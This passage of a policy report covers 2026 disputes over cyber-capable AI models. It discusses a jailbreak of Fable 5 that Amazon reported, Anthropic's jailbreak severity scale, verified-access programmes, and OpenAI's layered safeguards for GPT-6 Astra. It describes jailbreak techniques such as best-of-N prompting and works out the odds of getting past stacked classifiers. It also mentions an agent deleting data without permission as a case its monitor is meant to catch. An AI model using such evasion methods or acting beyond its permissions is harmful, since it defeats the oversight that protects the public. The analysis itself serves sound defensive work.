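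This is a strong answer to the claim that Amazon's results were dangerous in themselves, since an attacker could have got them elsewhere. But Anthropic chose and ran the tests, and it gave no success rates. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. A technique that makes a model find easy flaws might also make it find hard ones, and then the results would understate the danger. Anthropic says the technique did not do this, but it has not published the tests that support this.

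Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She thinks defenders need this kind of help from AI models. She is an experienced outsider, but Anthropic chose to show her the report. Amazon has said little. Its spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask large cloud companies about security risks and that Amazon doesn't share details of those discussions. This statement doesn't support the officials' version or contradict Anthropic's.

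The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, was the obvious body to judge the dispute. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published this assessment, so the public knows of it only through Anthropic. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the administration stopped CAISI in June from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 just days before the suspension, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision.

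Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of treating the problem as isolated. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details to act on.

Trust between the government and Anthropic was already poor. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that Anthropic then gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos beyond the 111 the government had approved. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export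 controls before Fable 5 launched. If so, Amazon's report triggered a decision that part of the government already wanted.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Just after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had also claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5, posting screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek, for *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The hacker had got past the model's own refusals, but the separate classifiers still worked.

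Anthropic may have been right about the danger, but it was using a narrow definition of a jailbreak. On 30 June it defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and it counts refusal training as a safeguard. By that definition the hacker had found a jailbreak, though it may have been harmless.

Anthropic distinguishes three degrees of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something the classifiers would normally block, but which is within the safety margin or only slightly beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous ability, which limits what an attacker can do, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, as minor. It expects people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow ones, and thinks it is probably impossible to make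 any model immune.

### Scoring the Amazon finding

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating such findings, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines scores on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
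- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter kept confidential gets zero.

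The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may then raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, even if the technique was unreliable.

A technique that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been. Anthropic needs this rule because it adds the scores together. A technique that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk, no matter how many people know about it, but without the rule it would still get points for discoverability.

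The table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding, using what is publicly known. The scores are illustrative.

| Criterion | Score on Anthropic's account | Why a critic might score it higher |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero: weaker models found the same flaws | The technique might also expose flaws that weaker models miss |
| Breadth | Low: several flaws, but one kind of task | Officials claimed it opened the full range of cyber abilities |
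| Ease of weaponization | Low to medium: one demonstration, no working attack | Exploit code leaves an attacker with less to do |
| Discoverability | Low: Amazon reported it privately | Amazon's researchers found it within two days of the launch |

By Anthropic's account, the first row alone makes the finding CJS-0. A critic who gives even one point for capability gain must also count the other three rows, which could raise the result by more than one level. Testing whether the technique, used on the original version of Fable 5, can find flaws that weaker models can't could resolve the disagreement. Customers can't run this test because the new classifier blocks the technique, but Anthropic could, and so could government testers with access to the old safeguards.

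The baseline for capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

Judging a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond other available models is reasonable for one flaw, but not when companies use each other's products as the baseline. If one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, jailbreaking any comparable model adds less capability. Each developer could then truthfully rate its own jailbreaks as minor while the help available to attackers kept growing. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 depended partly on models it had released itself.

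### How far the framework has been adopted

Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its access programme for Mythos models. The company plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to new jailbreaks, and says it will begin deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe ones as soon as it confirms their severity.

By August there was little sign of wider adoption. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, welcomed the scale as a start on a shared framework and called on other developers to join the work. They complained that companies still graded reports about their own models, often by unpublished rules, and had an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models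 for several developers before release. In its experience, developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity. A published scale makes such disputes easier to follow, but the developer still does the grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports instead.

Anthropic opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave praised. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Its programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons does require confidentiality. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since a cyber jailbreak had led the US government to restrict Fable 5.

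### The terms of the return

Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use it, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him as citing "significant progress" in the talks. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The government knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 would be open to the public and its safety depended on its classifiers.

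Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, referring to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

The visible change was the new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts would also give Anthropic's monitoring more to detect. The company says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99 per cent figure covers only this technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles others.

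As a result, users saw more fallbacks to Opus 4.8 during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. If the blocked behaviour was as routine as Anthropic said, the classifier prevented little direct harm, and its main benefit to customers was that it helped bring Fable 5 back. If the officials were right about the bypass, the classifier prevented considerably more harm.

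Anthropic also promised to let government officials test models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work with the government and other companies on a voluntary industry standard.

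These promises carry a clearer penalty than most promises AI companies make. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. But customers can't see whether Anthropic is keeping those commitments, and the Commerce Department would decide what counted as a failure.

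The episode also made the June executive order look less voluntary. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The order had not authorised a licensing system, but a developer that had seen Fable 5 become unavailable in an evening had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, as long as a transparent process set out in law governed its use.

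### What customers learned about depending on one provider

Customers usually judge a provider on the quality of its answers, its prices and how it handles their data. The suspension added the risk that a government could withdraw access within a day, which few customers would have planned for and no provider can rule out. Businesses lost Anthropic's best model on a Friday night without warning and did not know for 18 days when they would get it back, even though Anthropic had not gone bankrupt or broken its contracts.

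The rule especially affected companies with foreign staff because it covered those employees even at American offices. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality. A business that can show which of its users are American might keep part of its access under a similar order. However, the provider would have to be able to apply the rule customer by customer, which Anthropic could not do in June.

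The chief executive of ThreatAware, a security company, argued in TechRadar's *Why governance and visibility are the real defense against AI sovereignty risks* that businesses should keep a list of every AI tool they use, the data it can reach, who has access, and which work would stop if a provider or government changed the rules. He has an interest in selling security products, but the advice is sound, because a company that doesn't know which of its systems call Fable 5 will only find out when they fail.

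Customers could reduce the risk most easily by having an older model ready. Opus 4.8 remained available throughout, so a business that had already tested its work on it could continue with somewhat worse results. A contract with a second American provider offers less protection than it seems to, because the government restricted OpenAI's newest model two weeks after Anthropic's. Both interventions affected models that were new or not yet on general sale, which is a reason to avoid relying on a model for essential work in its first weeks. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would keep its copy whatever happened to the developer, but it would have to maintain the system and supply its own safeguards.

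Whichever backup a business chooses, it can test the arrangement by switching off its main model for a day and seeing what stops working.

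## Verified access to less restricted models

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026 because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals. A provider that knows who its customers are can withhold a model's most dangerous abilities from the public and still offer them to some customers through verified access. Anthropic began its largest programme of this kind, Project Glasswing, two months before the suspension.

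### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to the launch post, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another flaw was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

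Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably stop attackers from using Mythos Preview to find software flaws. It therefore offered the model to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Willison accepted this reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

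The 11 launch partners were all American and included Microsoft, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and for most, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing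 cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

Outsiders also reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview without authorisation. When 200 organisations can use a model, its security depends on how well the least careful one protects its accounts. Anthropic has acknowledged that some misuse of its models involves stolen business credentials. It finds this misuse difficult to detect unless it can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour.

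### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. Still, the fixes show that a partner with its own engineers could fix many flaws.

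Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Found to be real flaws | 1,587 |
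| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the assessed flaws were real, but the reviewers confirmed the severity of only 62 per cent. If that share holds for all 6,202, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That estimate would be too high if the reviewers started with the most convincing reports.

The security expert Bruce Schneier criticized what the last row describes. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

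Anthropic had a legitimate reason to withhold some of the details. Researchers usually give developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and many of those periods had not ended. Releasing the details earlier would have helped attackers. For many flaws, Anthropic instead published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document and changes if anyone edits it. Once a patch is out, Anthropic can release the document, and anyone can recompute the code to check that the company hasn't rewritten its findings since April. But readers can't use the hashes to confirm the totals or judge how serious the remaining flaws are.

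Anthropic cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. The security company XBOW found it significantly better than existing models on a test of exploiting websites. These results support the claim that Mythos was unusually good at attacks, but Schneier's objection was about finding flaws. Outsiders can better judge its ability to find flaws as the partners publish their results. Anthropic at first restricted such publication, but ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reported that it later loosened the confidentiality terms.

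### Anthropic's three access tiers

In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's abilities without direct access to the model. Business customers could use it to scan their own code through a product called Claude Security, and security companies could build it into their tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer might receive a list of suggested patches but have no way to ask the model for an exploit. This limited access reduces the risk from a malicious customer, but it is less useful to a researcher who wants to pursue an unexpected lead.

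Anthropic expanded direct access on 6 October by adding Mythos models to its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously loosened safeguards on some Opus and Sonnet models. Project Glasswing's members are moving into the highest of the program's three tiers (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
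| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, such as power grids |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All applicants must verify their identity and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for evidence of experience. A company with its own testing team might submit professional certifications or a redacted test report, while a testing firm could cite a flaw it was recently credited with finding. The organisation must also attest that it has certain security controls, including background checks and devices it manages. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

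No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or physical damage. In an approval email to one customer, Anthropic (2026) listed ransomware development among the work it still blocks. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so a penetration tester who asks a biology question faces the same biology classifiers as everyone else.

Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence. Approved customers who still get blocked can submit the details through a form, and staff will review the block. Anthropic decides both cases itself and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

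### OpenAI and Google's restricted access

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, two months before Glasswing. At first it applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model already on general sale. OpenAI wanted its classifiers to interrupt legitimate security workers less often. Teams that needed a more capable or permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Even trusted users could not use the models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or carry out destructive or unauthorised tests.

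The programme now has two separate approvals, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, the latter for more specialised models. OpenAI approves access for a particular person or service, project, model and product, so approval for one project may not apply to the next. Customers who use its GPT-6 Cyber model must also specify which internet addresses their requests will come from. OpenAI's own support staff handle appeals against suspensions.

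Approval also leaves customers with much of the responsibility. A security agent may be able to run programs and change systems, so a verified customer with good intentions could still cause damage if the agent strayed into someone else's network. OpenAI tells developers to check each sensitive action against the limits of the authorised test before the agent carries it out.

In September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra's advanced security abilities first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and also restricted initial access to it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). By then all three companies had held back a new model, or some of its abilities, from the general public.

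### Verified access in biology

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life scientists access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic set it up with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by 27 August. Other professional biologists had to keep using Opus models, because Fable 5 still blocked most of their work.

OpenAI's comparable programme is open only to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use of the model. The models can then answer dual-use questions in more detail. An independent biologist can't join just by proving their identity, whereas an independent security researcher can join Anthropic's Defense Access that way.

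Under its contract with OpenAI, an institution may do only the research described in its approved application, such as developing vaccines or analysing genetic data. Inaccurate or outdated information in the application can put the institution in material breach. The contract gives an honest institution a reason to keep its staff within the agreed work, and gives OpenAI clear grounds to end access for any institution that doesn't.

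### What customers give up

Individuals who apply to Anthropic's cyber programme need a physical government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. These checks can make it harder for someone to return under a new name after losing access, but they establish only who the customer is. An employee with a clean record, or a thief with that employee's login, could still misuse the model. Anthropic tries to limit the risk from stolen logins by requiring customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow API keys.

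Customers must also stick to their declared purpose. Approval normally covers independent bug hunting and security work on an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval for each service or product, and Anthropic can remove the firm from the programme if it starts without that approval.

The third drawback is the loss of privacy. Anthropic requires members of the programme to let it store their data, unless they have an exemption. Security teams have good reason to be uneasy about this, since their prompts may describe unfixed flaws in their own systems.

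### Fable 5's data-retention rule

The 30-day data retention rule that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 also affects businesses that never apply for verified access. It covers prompts and answers on every Mythos-class model. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the rule overrode contracts with some businesses under which Anthropic stored nothing. To use Fable 5, these customers had to turn on retention for the relevant part of their account, or in some cases set up a separate one. They could keep zero retention elsewhere, but only with older models. Subscribers to Anthropic's consumer plans saw no change because it already stored their conversations.

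Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of why checking requests one at a time isn't enough. An attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. The successful version may look harmless by itself, but the attack is much easier to recognise when that version is seen with the failed attempts.

Anthropic says its staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and each access goes into a log that they can't alter. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Most customers have to take this on trust, but eligible organisations can use their own encryption keys and get a record of who has accessed their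 data.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets regulated companies keep the logs themselves and control the encryption keys. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers and announced it at the start of September with the release of Fable 5.1. Its automated monitoring looks for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and warns the customer's staff. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, though cloud providers charge for the storage. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

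This is a reasonable way to catch a thief or a rogue employee, because a bank's security team has good reason to act on the warning. It is less reliable if the organisation itself is misusing the model, since the people reviewing the warning may be the ones misusing it.

The system is rolling out in phases. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests and that the company can withdraw the arrangement. For these customers, Anthropic has temporarily given up some of the monitoring it said in June it needed. This exception may be sensible for well-known companies, but it also suggests that the original rule was broader than the risk required.

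For security work, OpenAI adds checks on individual requests if it doesn't store a customer's data, so the customer may gain privacy but face more interruptions.

### Whether defenders gain a head start

The argument for giving defenders a powerful model first is that they can use the extra time to repair their software. To benefit fully, they have to find a flaw, confirm it, report it, write a patch and get people to install it before attackers have a model that can find the same flaw. Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster, and in May Anthropic acknowledged that the later steps had become the bottleneck.

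If open-source maintainers wrote all 75 patches in the 45 days after Glasswing's launch, they wrote 50 a month. At that rate, fixing the estimated 3,900 serious flaws would take six and a half years. This is a generous estimate of their pace, because Anthropic had been scanning their code for longer than 45 days. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. To finish in that time, maintainers would have to write between 325 and 650 patches a month.

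The rate should rise as maintainers work through the reports they already have. Anthropic also thinks it missed some patches that maintainers released unannounced. It says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average may include only finished patches, and the 455 reported flaws still unpatched could take much longer. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up, and the company had another 827 confirmed flaws to report.

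A patch also protects only the people who install it. Researchers usually wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details of a flaw, to give users time to update. A company that runs its software on its own servers can finish updating sooner than one whose software runs on millions of privately owned machines.

Large companies have done much better than volunteers at patching flaws. In three weeks, Claude Security's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100. Anthropic attributes this largely to customers fixing their own code. Opus 4.7 was on general sale, so defenders could have gained some of Glasswing's benefits without a restricted model.

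Most of Anthropic's support has been credits for using the model rather than money to pay for people's time. It originally offered $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations, and a $35 million fund for open-source security announced in August also consists of credits. Credits can help an organisation sort reports and draft patches, but someone who understands the software still needs to check the result.

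At least one competitor caught up sooner than Anthropic's June estimate implied. On 1 September, less than five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI restricted those abilities too, so attackers did not immediately gain them. Defenders lose their lead when attackers get a comparable model without effective safeguards, whether through a jailbreak, stolen access or an open-weight release.

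The head start is worthwhile even if defenders don't finish before a competitor releases a similar model. Every patch leaves attackers with one fewer way in, and companies that scan new code before release can avoid adding flaws. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview entirely to itself, defenders would have had none of these benefits by then. However, finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them creates a growing list of unpatched weaknesses, which would be extremely useful to anyone who stole it. The head-start argument is therefore convincing for companies that can quickly fix their own systems, but much weaker for volunteers who already have more reports than they can handle.

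### Who gets left out

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raised the concern that success in cybersecurity now depends partly on access to the best models, which AI companies control. It used to depend largely on talent, data and infrastructure. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, could use Mythos Preview from the start, while most of their smaller competitors could not.

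Anthropic says it chose organisations whose software many others depend on. This is a good reason to start with the makers of operating systems, because one fix can protect millions of people. It is a weaker reason to give some security vendors an advantage over others, although their products also run on many customers' machines.

Smaller companies have more options than they did in April. They can buy security tools that use Mythos or apply for access themselves. Prices have also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview to starting prices of $8 and $40 for the newer Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Independent researchers can apply for Defense Access with an ordinary paid subscription.

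The rules still favour established firms. Individuals, however experienced, can't get Red Team Access, which covers exploit development. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide recent evidence of client work, so a new company doesn't qualify even if its founders are excellent researchers. Nobody can yet get approval under the programme for a product that lets customers prompt the model directly, which rules out some of the more ambitious products a start-up might build.

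Foreign users depend on the US government as well as on Anthropic for access. When the export controls on Mythos 5 began to ease in June, Anthropic restored access for a group of American organisations first, and its international partners had to wait. Because the government takes part in reviewing Specialized Access, a European team testing its own power grid may need the cooperation of US officials. Anthropic has said it wants to expand much further abroad, but the June controls showed that it can't promise this on its own.

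These exclusions matter less if they are brief. OpenAI predicted in February that many providers would soon offer models, including open-weight ones, with strong cyber abilities. If that is right, small firms and foreign researchers won't have to wait long, but the head start used to justify excluding them will be short too.

Anthropic could make its selection of applicants easier to trust by publishing how many it accepts and rejects, by country and size of organisation. Applicants can see what they need to show from the criteria Anthropic published in October, which is an improvement on choosing partners by invitation. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could also hear appeals from rejected applicants, who for now can only ask Anthropic to reconsider.

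## OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra at its highest cyber-risk level

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after rating it Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. In April, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because it lacked reliable safeguards. OpenAI believed it had such safeguards for Astra, so it offered the model to the public and restricted only its most dangerous abilities.

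### What the Critical level requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated High makes known kinds of attack significantly easier, while a Critical model could create a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of the following:

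- find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human help
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could cause harm before release. Under the framework, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI can decide which safeguards a model needs without outside approval. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends them, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

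OpenAI can release the model only if it judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version of the framework, objected that for misuse it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

### From "cannot rule out" to release

In December 2025, OpenAI was still preparing for its models to reach the High level of cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of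 the model as an agent.

OpenAI then published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it intended to release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

This may not have satisfied the rule to halt development, because smaller training runs and tests continued under the new controls. OpenAI could argue that the rule applied only after the formal designation on 1 September, but then any company could avoid a halt by delaying the designation. It could more reasonably argue that the security rules it wrote in August were the missing Critical standard. However, it published a description of its new controls rather than a standard outsiders could measure them against.

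OpenAI also said on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. No new version seems to have appeared before the release. The September announcements repeat the 2025 definition of Critical almost word for word and don't mention a revision. OpenAI therefore apparently didn't lower the threshold to release Astra, although it released the model under a framework it had just said was not broad enough. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust the requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly acknowledged the change. It acknowledged no such change for Astra.

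The designation rested largely on tests by OpenAI's own experts. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, without suggesting how. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

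Irregular, an outside laboratory, confirmed that Astra was much more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the easy challenges in one set of realistic attacks rose from 14 to 63 per cent. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so its results alone might not have justified a Critical rating. OpenAI seems to have rated the model cautiously. The rating was partly an admission against the company's interest, but it also advertised how powerful the model was.

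### The argument that the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI had to guard against the possibility that a malicious customer could use Astra for an attack, and that Astra could attack something on its own initiative while doing legitimate work. On 1 September OpenAI said its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The full report behind that judgment is internal, so outsiders have to judge the safeguards from the evidence published for each layer of protection.

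The first layer is refusal training. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI ran this test itself, with the classifiers off, and reports no outside replication in the system card. The comparison favours Astra because attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training. On cybersecurity conversations from real use, Astra scored 0.970 for safety on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly below its predecessor's 0.983.

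SecureBio, an outside non-profit research group, tested refusals in biology. It found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also answered fewer harmless requests, 95.3 per cent compared with 99 per cent.

In the next layer, classifiers read both the conversation and the model's activations. In higher-risk uses, if the activations suggest a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text while a second check decides whether to block it. In OpenAI's tests, the model that makes the final judgment on flagged conversations performed about as well as the version used with GPT-5.5. Astra is far more capable than GPT-5.5, so the safety argument depends on improvements elsewhere.

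OpenAI searched for jailbreaks automatically, and one measured part of that search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. The search found new ways to get the model's help with writing exploits, which OpenAI then took steps to block. Four private companies also attacked the safeguards and got feedback on which layer had stopped them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how much forbidden help a technique unlocks and how much it weakens the model's work. This is the best outside evidence that the safeguards prevent misuse. But OpenAI doesn't name the companies or say how long they tried, and its summary leaves out any lesser jailbreaks they may have found.

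Layers help most when they fail on different requests. Suppose that refusals fail on 8.5 per cent of jailbreak attempts, as in OpenAI's test, and that the classifiers miss 5 per cent of harmful answers (an invented figure). If the failures are independent, the share of attempts that gets past both is:

0.085 × 0.05 ≈ 0.004

That is about one attempt in 235. If the same disguise fools both layers, the share could be as high as one in 20. OpenAI's tests of the complete system are therefore more informative than the refusal rate, but the company published much less detail about them.

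A separate monitor is meant to catch Astra acting on its own initiative. It reads Astra's reasoning and actions while Astra works as an agent, and can pause or end the task if it finds, for example, that Astra is deleting data without permission. In some products, users can review what happened and let the task continue. In the API, a stopped task can't resume.

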